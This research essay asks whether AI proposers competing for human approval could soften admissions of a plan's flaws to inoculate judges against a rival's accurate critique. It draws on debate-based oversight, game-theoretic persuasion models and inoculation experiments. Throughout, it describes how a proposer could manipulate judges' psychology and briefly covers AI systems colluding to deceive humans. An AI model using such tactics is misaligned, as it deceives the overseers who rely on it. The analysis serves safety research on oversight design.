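# Inoculation against a rival's criticism when AI proposers compete for human approval

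## How AI proposers compete, and what inoculation would mean there

Some designs for using advanced AI safely make AI systems compete for human approval. A *proposer* submits a plan and gains if the plan is approved. Its *rivals* are other proposers, which submit alternatives and gain by exposing flaws in its plan. A *judge*, normally a human, chooses between the plans. This arrangement protects people only if the judge gives accurate criticism the weight it deserves. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people who first meet a weak version of an argument often resist the strong version later, an effect they call inoculation. A proposer might exploit this effect by admitting a mild version of a flaw before a rival describes it accurately.

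### The open agency model

Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, described the design that best fits this picture, which he calls an open agency. He contrasts it with the older idea of a single AI agent that holds its goals internally, makes plans that others may be unable to read, and acts on them. An open agency divides that work among many systems. Generative models, which turn a prompt into many possible outputs as today's language models do, produce diverse plans, most of which are discarded. Diverse critics help choose among the plans. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while monitors report on progress and humans revise the plan as they go.

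Drexler insists that this division of labour describes roles, and that a very large and capable model could fill any of them. So it doesn't keep the proposers weak, and the judge may face systems that argue far better than any human. He also says that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. That is sensible, but it makes a proposer's chances depend on its wording as well as its engineering.

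Drexler made the competition explicit in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), where generative models "compete to develop brilliant proposals and critiques" and humans choose with advice from AI systems that compete to identify problems. In the later *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, competing models again supply both the options and "sharper critiques". A rival that criticizes a proposal in this scheme can therefore also have its own plan to promote.

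Most of Drexler's argument concerns collusion, in which the AI systems quietly agree to deceive the humans. He proposes making collusion hard to organise by using many systems with different training and opposed objectives, limiting the channels between them, and including critics, any one of which could break a deal by telling the truth. Sceptics answer that systems much smarter than their overseers would find a way to cooperate if all of them stood to gain. Inoculation is a separate problem that would remain even if collusion were eliminated, because the judge can still undervalue a rival's accurate criticism.

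One of Drexler's safeguards might make this worse. He favours fixed models that treat each problem as a one-off decision, because repeated dealings make collusion easier. But a model with no history also has no reputation to protect, unless humans keep a record of which models' admissions later turned out to be too mild.

### Why rivals should expose flaws

The case for expecting rivals to find and publicise flaws comes largely from AI debate, a procedure in which two AI systems argue before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems on questions too hard for a human to answer alone. Both systems see a question or a proposed action, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever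 raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Each side can therefore gain by pointing out what the other has left out.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know about passports beforehand, because each side has a reason to bring them up.

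Irving and colleagues' argument depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, they hope both sides will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Their mathematics helps to show where inoculation would enter. Take the shortest debate. Alice makes a statement *x* about a question *q*, Bob replies with *y*, and the judge *H* returns 1 for Alice or 0 for Bob. Alice can force a win when

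∃*x* ∀*y* : *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when some opening of hers beats every possible reply. Longer debates add further alternating turns. With enough of them, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size. The proof, however, picks a judge *H* to suit the problem, whereas a human judge comes as he or she is. And since *H* takes *x* and *y* together, nothing in the formula prevents an opening from changing how the judge reads the reply. If a mild admission in *x* leads the judge to shrug off an accurate *y*, Alice can win with a flawed plan.

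The early evidence for the premise could not have revealed such an effect. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels in all to a judge that could not see the rest. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the dishonest side had to commit to its false answer in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of debates. But the judge was an image classifier that saw only the final set of pixels, so the order in which they were revealed could not affect its decision, and inoculation in its classic form is an effect of order. Irving and colleagues also tried a similar game informally with human players, using a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog, and reported that lying was extremely difficult.

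People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues thought well-trained debaters would probably learn to use this tendency, for good or ill. They suggested telling judges to punish misleading statements once the opponent has exposed them, but this helps only if the judge accepts that the opponent has done so.

The premise is also about lies, but a proposer can understate a flaw without lying. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict leaves debaters free to choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their formal model, a debater uses that freedom to pass the judge information about some hidden matter while still winning the debate at an acceptable rate. Even if each round leaks little information, the total can grow in proportion to the number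 of rounds. Their model differs from inoculation because the verdict stays correct, whereas a proposer that softens an admission would use the same freedom to change the verdict.

### What inoculation is

Inoculation raises a person's resistance to an argument by first exposing them to a weakened version of it. Like the weakened virus in a vaccine, this version should be too feeble to change the person's position but strong enough to trigger defences such as critical thinking (van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Compton, 2020, *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*). An inoculation message usually has two parts: a forewarning of an attack and a refutation of it before it arrives (American Psychological Association consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*).

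Researchers call the second part refutational preemption. The psychologist William McGuire, who named the theory, first tested it on beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. Much recent work uses the theory against misinformation, but it also applies to accurate criticism. The definition in *Inoculation theory* (2024) refers to weakened and stronger "challenges", which can include accurate criticisms.

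However, a proposer's mild admission fits the theory imperfectly in two ways. First, it will seldom come with a forewarning. People are motivated to resist when they feel that their position is vulnerable. Compton and van der Linden (2026), in *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, note that raising and refuting a counterargument can be enough to produce this feeling, but that some research attributes it mostly to the forewarning. Second, classic inoculation defends a position that the person already holds, while a judge who has just read a plan may lean only slightly towards it. The theory may still apply in that case, since Compton and van der Linden cite newer work on people who do not yet hold the position.

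### A water plant

Suppose a city wants a new control system for its water plant, and proposer A submits a plan. Deep in the section on maintenance, A writes that the backup controller "may need an occasional manual restart". Rival B then produces test logs showing that the backup controller failed in 3 of 10 power cuts. The judge remembers the line about restarts, thinks A has already covered the point, and approves A's plan.

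A's sentence is arguably true, since an operator may well be able to restart the controller by hand. But it leaves out that the failures happen during power cuts, when a plant needs its backup, and "occasional" doesn't give the rate. If the logs are representative and the plant loses power four times a year, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. This is a *softened disclosure*, in which the proposer itself mentions a real flaw but understates it. In a *full disclosure*, A would have written that the controller failed in 3 of 10 power cuts and that someone must then restart it by hand.

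Irving and colleagues suggest that when arguments rest on uncertain evidence, debaters should state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack an overstatement. The same rule would help here, because if A had put a number on "occasional", B could have contested that number.

There are at least four routes by which the judge might come to discount B:

1. B's critique seems a repetition of something that A has already said.
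2. The judge has a counterargument ready, because A's mention of the flaw came with a fix, the manual restart.
3. A seems more honest for having raised the matter, so the judge trusts A's account of how serious it is.
4. B seems to exaggerate, because "3 in 10" sounds alarmist next to "occasional".

Inoculation research bears most directly on the ready counterargument. In *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents*, refutational preemption works partly by giving people arguments they can reuse when the attack comes. The impression that B exaggerates has a partial parallel in a study, described by Compton and van der Linden, of parody videos that corporate front groups had made to sway opinion on internet policy. Viewers who had received an inoculation message resisted the videos' arguments better and thought less of the sponsor. Unlike B, however, that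 sponsor had earned some distrust. The idea that A gains by seeming honest belongs to related research on "stealing thunder", the trial lawyer's habit of revealing damaging facts before the other side can. The impression of repetition requires only that the judge stop reading closely, so it hardly needs a theory of resistance.

These routes would differ in what the judge remembers and believes afterwards. A judge who thought B's critique was a repetition may be unable to recall the figure of 3 in 10, while one who thought B was exaggerating will recall it but not believe it.

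The mention could also backfire on A. Compton and van der Linden describe an attempt to inoculate people against late-night comedians' jokes about a politician. It failed, and in some instances it hurt the candidate, perhaps because a warning about something so trivial led people to reconsider their support. In another study they describe, researchers warned people about sarcastic persuasion, and those who then met a literal argument resisted it less. By analogy, a line about restarts might prompt the judge to look for problems with the backup controller, and the judge would then give B's logs more weight than otherwise.

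### When an admission becomes a failure

Proposers ought to admit flaws, and a definition that counted every admission as manipulation would be useless. The failure at issue has four parts, all of them necessary:

- the plan has a real flaw;
- the proposer mentions the flaw in a way that understates it;
- a rival then criticises the flaw accurately;
- the judge gives that criticism less weight than he or she would have given it without the mention.

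The case depends on all of these conditions. If the controller works perfectly, A was merely overcautious. If A gave the full figure, B's critique repeats what A said, and the judge is right to move on. If B misread the logs, resistance to B's critique is good, like the resistance that anti-misinformation campaigns are designed to build. If the judge reads both statements and weighs B's properly, A's vague sentence does no harm.

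The fourth part needs care, because a sensible judge will often react less to B after hearing from A. Suppose the judge first assumes that the controller fails in 2% of power cuts, raises this to 5% after reading A's admission, and then to 25% after seeing B's logs. The logs moved the estimate by 20 points, and would have moved it by 23 without A's admission. The judge ends at 25% either way, so nothing has gone wrong. The failure occurs if the judge who read A's admission ends at, say, 10%. The relevant comparison is between this judge's final estimate and that of a judge who saw the same critique but no admission.

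Discounting B for other reasons does not count as inoculation either. A careful judge may give the figure less weight because ten power cuts is a small sample, compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from roughly 7% to 65%. The judge would do so whatever A had written.

None of the four parts involves intent. A may not know how bad the flaw is and need not have planned anything. If plans with soft admissions win approval more often than plans with frank admissions or none, training or selection on approval will favour soft admissions, even if no system has reasoned about the judge's psychology.

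Two searches, the second a brief check of recent preprints and the medical index PubMed, found no direct test of this failure, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. The nearest recent work is about other questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used a three-round debate before a single judge. It instructed each AI debater to point out flaws in its opponent's arguments and forbade it to concede its own assigned statement, which leaves little room for admissions of any kind.

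Two other studies used AI judges and found different faults in them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic mainly helped the judge withhold reward from bad answers. Most of the failed decisions came from accepting the proposer's way of breaking up the problem or from taking its claims and examples as proof. The first of these errors resembles the water plant case, where A has already told the judge what sort of problem the controller has. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which concerns training on feedback from an AI judge, a deliberately weakened judge echoed the proposer's reasoning when it heard the proposer alone, but a critic who spoke second swayed it easily. Such a judge errs in the opposite direction by giving the rival too much weight, and a softened admission might do little to protect a proposer.

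## Game-theoretic models of when a softened admission pays

A softened admission can hurt the proposer by telling the judge about a flaw that might never have come to light. It helps only if it weakens a critique the rival may make later by enough to outweigh that harm. Economists have built several models in which biased parties argue before a judge, and in most of them the judge reasons too well for the tactic to work. Working through the arithmetic for such a judge is the easiest way to see what has to go wrong for it to succeed.

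### A worked example

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the judge starts with a belief of 0.70 that A's plan is good, which is odds of 7 to 3. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | good plan) / P(evidence | bad plan).

Suppose B's critique is four times as likely to appear if the plan is bad as if it is good. Seeing the critique then divides the judge's odds that the plan is good by 4, which lowers the judge's belief from 0.70 to 0.37.

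Now suppose A makes a softened disclosure first. A mild mention of a flaw is weak evidence, so assume it divides the odds by only 1.1, which lowers belief to 0.68. If B never delivers the critique, A has lost two percentage points and gained nothing. If B delivers it and the judge gives it full weight, the odds fall by a further factor of 4 and belief ends at 0.35, slightly lower than if A had kept quiet.

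That calculation treats the mention and the critique as separate pieces of evidence, but in the water plant case they overlap. After A's admission, the judge should therefore divide the odds by only about 3.6 (4 ÷ 1.1) on seeing the logs. Belief then ends at 0.37, the same as without the admission. The failure begins only when the judge divides by less than 3.6.

Suppose the judge who has heard A's admission treats the critique as only twice as likely under a bad plan as under a good one. The judge's belief after exposure is now 0.51.

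| | No critique from B | Critique from B |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps quiet | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| A softens, and the critique keeps its full weight | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| A softens, and the judge counts the overlap once | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| A softens, and the judge discounts the critique | 0.68 | 0.51 |

Whether A gains overall depends on the chance *p* that B finds and exposes the flaw. If the probability of approval is proportional to the judge's belief, the admission costs A about 0.020 when B stays silent and earns A about 0.146 when B speaks. It pays when

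0.146*p* > 0.020(1 − *p*),

which holds once *p* passes about 12%. A rival that has its own plan to promote and can run its own tests could easily be that dangerous.

The threshold depends a lot on the assumptions. If the critique still divides the odds by 3 after the admission, *p* has to exceed 31%, and if the judge ignores the critique, 6% is enough. A stronger admission raises the threshold. If the discounted critique still divides the odds by 2 but the admission divides them by 1.2 instead of 1.1, the threshold doubles to 24%, and at 1.5 it is 57%. At 2 the admission never helps A, because it does as much damage as the discount prevents. So if the size of the discount were fixed, A would do best with the mildest admission that still triggered it, and selection on approval would push proposers toward such admissions. Presumably the admission can only be so mild, since a judge who doesn't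 notice it has no reason to discount the critique.

The admission may also help B find the flaw. If A's mention of restarts raises the chance of exposure from 30% to 50%, A's average approval falls from 0.601 to 0.597 despite the discount. Penalties for understatement would raise the threshold too.

Approval in proportion to belief is a reasonable assumption when A doesn't know how good a plan the judge requires. If every bar between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of clearing it equals the judge's belief. If A knew the bar, its best choice would depend on the value. With a bar of 0.50, the softened admission saves the plan from rejection whenever B attacks and makes no difference otherwise, so any risk of exposure justifies it. With a bar of 0.60 it changes no decision, and with a bar of 0.69 the admission alone gets the plan rejected. When proposers compete, the bar is roughly the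 judge's opinion of the best alternative plan, which A will seldom know exactly.

The whole effect comes from the drop from 3.6 to 2. Bayes' rule does not produce this drop, and experiments would need to test whether people discount critiques this way.

### Why a biased expert admits anything

The judge in the example treats A's admission only as evidence about the plan. A shrewder judge would also treat it as evidence about A, and might reason that a proposer who volunteers a flaw is probably honest. In *Strategic argumentation* (2011), Wioletta Dziuda worked out how far a rational decision maker should follow that reasoning.

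In this game, an expert advises a decision maker choosing between two options, Left and Right. Each argument bearing on the choice favours one option, all arguments carry equal weight, and the quality of Right is the share of them that favour it. The expert can prove any argument he discloses, but he can't prove that he has disclosed them all, because the decision maker doesn't know how many there are. She also doesn't know whether he is honest and reveals everything, or is a persuader who wants her to choose Right whatever its quality.

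Dziuda looked for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing strategy alone. In all of them the persuader slants his reports towards Right but still includes some arguments for Left. An earlier draft, Dziuda (2006), gives the reasoning, which is by contradiction. Suppose that admitting arguments for Left lowered the decision maker's opinion of Right. Persuaders would then admit none, so she would know that any expert who admitted one trivial point was honest. She would take that expert's report at face value and, since it was almost entirely favourable, rate Right as nearly perfect. She would rate Right lower after a report with no admissions, because it might come from a persuader. But then persuaders would start admitting trivial points. Suppose instead that admissions raised her opinion. Persuaders would admit as much as they usefully could, so a report with no admissions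 would come only from experts who had nothing to admit, and she ought to give Right her highest rating after reading it. Both suppositions lead to contradictions, so small admissions can neither raise nor lower her opinion.

The decision maker ignores the arguments for Left because two inferences cancel out. Fewer of them mean that Right is better if the expert is honest, but that he is hiding more if he is a persuader. She therefore relies on the number of arguments for Right, which neither kind of expert has a reason to hide.

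An example calculated from Dziuda's equations illustrates the size of the effect. It assumes that a choice can involve up to 100 arguments, that every possible combination of totals for and against is equally likely, and that half of all experts are persuaders. A report with 40 arguments for Right and anywhere from 0 to 20 against it leaves the decision maker with the same estimate of Right's quality, about 0.66. A persuader whose option has 40 arguments for it and 60 against can get that estimate by admitting 5 or 20 of the 60, although the true quality is 0.40. An expert who reports 40 arguments for Right and admits 30 against it must be honest, because no persuader would admit that many, and the estimate is then 40/70, or 0.57. If only one expert in ten is a persuader, the number of arguments a persuader can admit without lowering the estimate falls to about 11, and the estimate rises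 to 0.78. Dziuda proves that, in general, the rarer persuaders are, the less each of them admits.

On this analysis, A's line about manual restarts should not make the judge trust A more, because it is the sort of thing a persuader would include. The judge could take an admission as a sign of honesty only if it was large enough to hurt A's case. Dziuda adds that if a few decision makers take reports at face value, even the rational ones should find two-sided reports more persuasive, which matters when the judges are human. This is probably because a persuader who makes admissions then loses some support among the naive, so admissions become a little informative again.

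Dziuda's decision maker can't be inoculated because she decides after hearing one report, so there is no later critique for her to discount. The expert also can't soften an argument, since he must either disclose it or hide it. The nearest equivalent is to break a flaw into several facts and disclose only some of them, for example by revealing that an operator can restart the controller but withholding the test logs. Dziuda conjectures that counter-propaganda would have less effect on people whom an expert had first convinced of his honesty with a two-sided message, and she cites experiments on mass communication that found this pattern. She doesn't prove the conjecture, and a proof would require adding a second speaker to her model.

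A second speaker would also change the result in the judge's favour. Dziuda notes that Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) studied a similar setting with two experts whose preferences were exactly opposed, and found that competition brought out all the information. B would reveal whatever A had left out. But *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, senders disclose less if they expect others to disclose more, so an extra sender can leave the receiver worse off. If testing a controller is expensive, B may leave the job to a third proposer, and A may face a lower chance of exposure than the number of rivals suggests.

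### Concessions and rebuttals

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked which rules of debate would lead a listener to the fewest wrong decisions. In their model, five independent aspects of a question each support one of two outcomes, and the listener wants the outcome that most of them support. Two debaters know which outcome each aspect supports. They can't lie, and each can raise only aspects that support his own side. The listener has time for only two arguments in total, so some mistakes are unavoidable.

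There are 32 possible combinations of the five aspects. The best rule gives the wrong outcome in 4 of them if one debater presents both arguments, the equivalent of 5 if the two debaters speak simultaneously with one argument each, and 3 if one speaks and the other replies. In the best rules for a debate with replies, the force of a reply depends on the argument it answers, even though the aspects are unrelated. In one of these rules, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 defeats the other.

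People seem to share the intuition that some replies fit better than others. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine debating which of two television channels was better. The opponent had just cited a report that favoured the other channel on Tuesday. About 69% thought a favourable report for Wednesday was a better reply than an equally favourable one for Thursday. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that this needn't be a fallacy. A debater may skip Wednesday because its report goes against him, and the listener can take the choice as an admission.

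The same inference could help or hurt A. If A mentions restarts and B attacks something else, the judge may reasonably conclude that B had nothing worse to report about the controller. If B has the test logs, it therefore needs to answer the admission directly, even if it might seem to repeat it.

Glazer and Rubinstein also considered letting a debater concede a point, which removes the mistakes entirely. The five aspects are arranged in a circle. If the first debater claims an aspect, he wins unless his opponent can show that one of the next two favours the opponent. If he concedes an aspect, he wins unless the opponent can claim either of its neighbours or the aspect two places after it. For example, if aspects 1, 2 and 4 support the first debater, he can concede aspect 5. The opponent then needs aspect 1, 2 or 4 but has none of them, so the first debater wins, which is the right result.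 If only two aspects support him, he has no winning move, whether he claims or concedes.

There are honest reasons for an admission to help the side that makes it. In this debate, the first debater gains from conceding because the listener can infer from the concession, and from the opponent's failure to answer it, which side the remaining aspects support. This works because a concession can't be vague. Each aspect supports one side or the other, so a debater can't concede half of it.

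Glazer and Rubinstein's listener follows a fixed rule, so a proposer can't exploit the listener's psychology. But a rule can give less weight to a reply because of earlier statements, and could even ignore every criticism of a conceded point. Their method would rule out such a rule if it caused more mistakes. Human judges have no such protection against bad rules of thumb. In Glazer and Rubinstein's example of a debate about five cities, the listener requires a debater to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the region. This rule sounds natural, but it leads to 7 mistakes, compared with 4 when the listener hears only one speaker.

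Their debaters always tell the truth. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan removed that restriction in *A Model of Expertise* (2001), in which two informed experts can say anything without penalty and nobody can check their statements. The decision maker hears one expert and then the other. No equilibrium of this game reveals all of the experts' information, even if their biases are opposed. With opposed biases, though, full revelation can become possible if the debate also includes a rebuttal.

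This is encouraging for designing a contest between proposers, but it depends on what the experts want. Each of Krishna and Morgan's experts prefers a decision somewhat to one side of the best one, so his preferred decision moves with the facts. A proposer rewarded only for approval wants approval whatever the facts are. If A always wants approval, B always wants rejection and neither can prove anything, they face the same contest whether the plan is good or bad, so the result can't depend on its quality. A rebuttal stage would then help only if the proposers could bring evidence that the judge can check. Krishna and Morgan's model also rules out inoculation, in the sense of an early statement making the decision maker underrate a later one, because she correctly allows for both experts' motives and strategies.

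### Arguments that only obscure

In all these models, a second speaker adds information or, at worst, adds nothing. In *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024) call this constructive argumentation and compare it with toxic argumentation, in which the second speaker can only blur what the first has revealed, for example by heaping contempt on the opponent until nobody listens.

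An accuser and a respondent compete for the support of citizens who don't know the true state of affairs. Each side fixes in advance how its statements will depend on the facts, much as a campaign lines up its experts and scripts before a televised debate. When one side's gain is the other's loss, a constructive debate reveals the whole truth. Either side can put all the facts in the open and the other can't take them back, so whichever side would do better with the facts known reveals them. A toxic debate reveals nothing, because either side can destroy all the information, and whichever side would do better with the citizens' original opinion does so. These results don't depend on who speaks first or how strongly the citizens favoured one side at the start.

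In the worked example, a perfectly constructive debate would move the judge's belief to 1 or 0, and a perfectly toxic one would leave it at 0.70 whether the plan is good or bad. A proposer with a bad plan would much prefer the toxic debate.

A softened disclosure resembles toxic argument in its effect, since the judge who divides the odds by 2 is acting as though someone had blurred B's critique before it reached him. But Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's citizens know both sides' strategies, so they can allow for the blurring and give what they hear the right weight. A debater can keep them ignorant but can't mislead them on average. The inoculated judge, by contrast, has B's logs in full and gives them too little weight. A proposer therefore couldn't inoculate these citizens, and the paper's conclusion about toxic debate doesn't carry over directly. The comparison does suggest that softened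 disclosures would be harder to moderate, because a moderator can try to cut off a debater who is merely making noise, but a line about occasional restarts looks like a constructive contribution.

### Judges whom a first speaker can sway

A could inoculate the judge only in a model where the judge doesn't already know how to interpret the evidence. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) let persuaders supply the interpretation. Everyone sees the same data. Each persuader offers an account of how the data arose, and the receiver adopts whichever account makes the data least surprising, given what he or she already believes. The receiver ignores how plausible the account was beforehand and doesn't consider that the persuader may have composed it after seeing the data.

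Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor who assumes a constant chance of success, and starts with no idea what it is, should give the sixth company a 57% chance. A persuader says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the chance to 80%. The exact sequence of results had a probability of 8.3% under the persuader's account, compared with 1.7% under a constant chance, so the investor adopts the persuader's account even if the chance never changed.

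To apply the method to the water plant, suppose that the three failures in B's logs happened in the first three of the ten power cuts. Suppose also that A had written that early tests "needed the occasional manual restart" before technicians adjusted the settings, but that the adjustment did nothing. With the same starting assumptions as in the entrepreneur example, the constant account gives a 33% chance of failure at the next power cut, and A's account gives 11%. A's account also fits the logs about 41 times better. A judge of this kind would agree with B's accurate figure of 3 in 10 but conclude that it described a problem now solved. Only one ordering in 120 puts all three failures first, so A would need luck to be able to tell this particular story. But a proposer that can search the logs before it writes its plan has many other patterns to try.

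Schwartzstein and Sunderam also ask what happens when persuaders compete, using a trial as their example. If the jurors weigh both sides' accounts together and the evidence is completely open to interpretation, the accounts cancel out and the jurors decide as they would have without the evidence. This hurts B, because a judge who started at 0.70 and needed 0.50 to approve would approve without A having to admit anything. Facts that leave no room for interpretation still affect the judge's belief, so B has good reason to present raw logs as well as a summary of them.

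Order starts to matter when jurors have time to absorb the first account into their beliefs. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give a case in which jurors initially lean towards acquittal, the prosecutor speaks first, and no later account from the defence can return them to that view. They call this preemptive framing, and it is the closest result in these models to the failure in question, although the prosecutor offers a favourable reading of the evidence and doesn't have to concede anything. They also find that receivers who are more sceptical of interested parties tend to respond less to all the data. A judge who distrusted both proposers might therefore discount B's accurate critique along with A's excuse.

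*Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) gives the first speaker a more durable advantage. Its receivers want to know what causes what. A naive receiver accepts any causal story that fits the data and keeps it until new data contradict it, while a sophisticated one accepts a story only after the data have ruled out all the others. The paper uses trade unions as an example. Union members earn more, and naive workers believe the unions' claim that membership raises pay. Opponents reply that better-paid workers are more likely to unionise, but this changes nobody's mind because it fits the same data equally well. In the paper's simplified history, a study comparing workplaces that narrowly voted for a union with workplaces that narrowly voted against one finally settles the matter, because its results are inconsistent with the unions' story.

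Suppose A claims in its plan for the water plant that the backup controller needs restarting when operators enter the wrong settings. The records show wrong settings and restarts occurring together, so a naive judge accepts the explanation. B replies that power cuts cause both. In Burkovskaya and Starkov's model, a speaker can often establish a causal link by revealing one or two well-chosen facts, but to dispel one he must reveal every common cause. If power cuts are only one of several common causes, the judge will still see a connection between settings and restarts and will keep A's explanation. B needs evidence that contradicts A's account, such as a failure with the correct settings in place, rather than a second account that fits the records equally well.

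Burkovskaya and Starkov use the word "inoculated" for a benign effect. They write that if the study of close votes had come out before the unions' campaign, it would have protected both naive and sophisticated workers against the unions' claim. On this view, whoever gets decisive evidence to the judge first has the advantage, so B would benefit from publishing its logs before the judge opens A's plan.

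## Experiments on resistance to later arguments

A rational judge gives B's critique its full weight whatever A has already admitted, so a softened disclosure can work only on less careful judges. For more than sixty years, psychologists have tested whether hearing a weak attack on a belief helps people resist a stronger one later. But these experiments nearly always paired the weak attack with a refutation, and most participants already held the belief under attack, so only some of the results apply to a proposer's softened disclosure.

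### The first experiment

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first of these studies, *The Relative Efficacy of Various Types of Prior Belief-Defense*, in 1961. They chose "cultural truisms", beliefs so common that people almost never hear them attacked. McGuire thought people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding contrary arguments. Someone who had never heard a case against brushing teeth would then be confident but unpractised at defending the belief, like a person raised in a germ-free room, and a strong attack could weaken the belief a lot.

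In the first of two sessions, students received a defence of some truisms and no defence of others. A *supportive* defence gave only reasons to believe the truism. A *refutational* defence mentioned arguments against it and then answered them. Some students read the defence and others wrote it, with or without an outline. They then rated their belief in each truism on a 15-point scale. In the second session, a few days later, they read strong attacks on the truisms and rated their belief again.

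Immediately after the first session, beliefs were stronger among students who had received the supportive defence than among those who had received the refutational defence. The attack reversed this order, and belief fell least among students who had received the refutational defence. A proposer faces the same trade-off, because the plan that looks best before B speaks may not look best afterwards.

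McGuire's explanation is less well supported than his result. Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, reports that about half the students who had to write a defence without an outline produced one argument or none, which fits the idea that people are unpractised at defending their beliefs. But when she asked students to write arguments against truisms and against more disputed statements, they came up with about as many against each. People may be less sheltered from contrary arguments than the germ-free room analogy suggests.

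### The replication

The 1961 report gave too little statistical detail to calculate the size of the effect. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication. The experiment used two beliefs: that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind, for which it reused McGuire's essays, and that it is important to invest in education. Dutch students read essays of 700 to 800 words that raised and refuted arguments against both beliefs (the inoculation condition), essays that only supported the beliefs, or nothing. They rated their beliefs on McGuire's 15-point scale, where 13 to 15 means "definitely true". Two to seven days later, they all read strong attacks on both beliefs and rated them again.

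The averages for the two beliefs together were as follows.

| | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supportive essays | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| No treatment | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

Fransen and colleagues give effect sizes as *f*, which for two groups is about half the difference between their averages in standard deviations. The inoculated students' drop was smaller than the supportive group's (*f* = 0.26) and the untreated group's (*f* = 0.21). They estimate from the incomplete 1961 figures that the original effects were 0.34 and 0.43, respectively, so the advantage over no treatment was about half as large in the new experiment.

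A judge's decision depends on their final level of belief. After the attack, the inoculated students' belief was 0.60 points higher than the untreated students', a difference equal to a little over a quarter of what the untreated students lost to the attack. The treatment also seems to have lowered belief by 0.22 points before the attack, although a gap that small could be chance. If a proposer faced those figures and wanted only to keep the judge's average belief high, it would do better to raise and refute a flaw when the chance of an attack exceeded 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.60), or about 27%.

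The results differed for the two beliefs. On education, the attack lowered untreated students' ratings by 3.04 points and inoculated students' ratings by 1.74 (*f* = 0.26). On antibiotics, the drops were 1.40 and 1.06, a difference that could easily be chance (*f* = 0.07). Fransen and colleagues suggest that sixty-year-old essays may no longer convince readers, and that students who had read nothing may have found antibiotics hard to rate. The gap between the groups' final ratings was more similar across the two beliefs, with inoculated students ending 0.51 points above untreated ones on antibiotics and 0.69 above them on education. Much of the apparent failure on antibiotics comes from the untreated group's low starting point of 12.39.

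Of the 1,331 students who began the study, 679 remained in the analysis. Most of the others were excluded for ordinary reasons, such as taking part twice or not coming back. But the researchers also removed 188 students who rated either belief below 10 after the first session. Some of them may have held the belief until they read the arguments against it, like a judge whom A's admission alone turns against the plan. The three final groups were of similar size, which suggests that there weren't many such students, but a proposer would still have to count such judges.

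### Fifty years of studies together

John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 cases in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010). Inoculation produced more resistance than no treatment, by about 0.43 standard deviations, and more than supportive messages, by about 0.22. Only about half of the studies made the second comparison. The analysis left out all of McGuire's own experiments because he reported too few statistics.

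Inoculation also protected people against arguments that the earlier message had not mentioned, about as well as against those it had refuted. Researchers call this umbrella protection. *Inoculation theory in the post‐truth era* (Compton, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which Norman Wong and Kylie Harrison gave young women who favoured the HPV vaccine a message defending either that vaccine or vaccines in general. A week later the women read an attack on the vaccine's safety and effectiveness, and the general message protected their attitudes as well as the specific one did. If this carried over to the water plant, A's line about restarts might weaken B's criticism of a different part of the plan.

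The usual explanation of inoculation combines *threat*, the feeling of vulnerability that motivates people to resist, with refutational preemption, which means rebutting opposing arguments in advance. Compton and colleagues say that an inoculation message can work even if people don't remember its content, so motivation should matter a good deal. But Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance with greater threat. Threat may matter less than the theory says, or the studies may have measured it poorly.

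The result makes the lack of a forewarning less of an obstacle for A, and an explicit warning might not even help. William Benoit concluded from a 1998 review of 12 studies that people who expect a persuasive message are less persuaded by it, but Wood and Quinn (2003) point out in *Forewarned and forearmed* that warning people of a message's topic and stance can make them either more resistant or more susceptible to it.

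Banas and Rains also found no significant effect of involvement, which is how much the issue matters to the person. So a judge isn't obviously safe from inoculation just because the decision is important.

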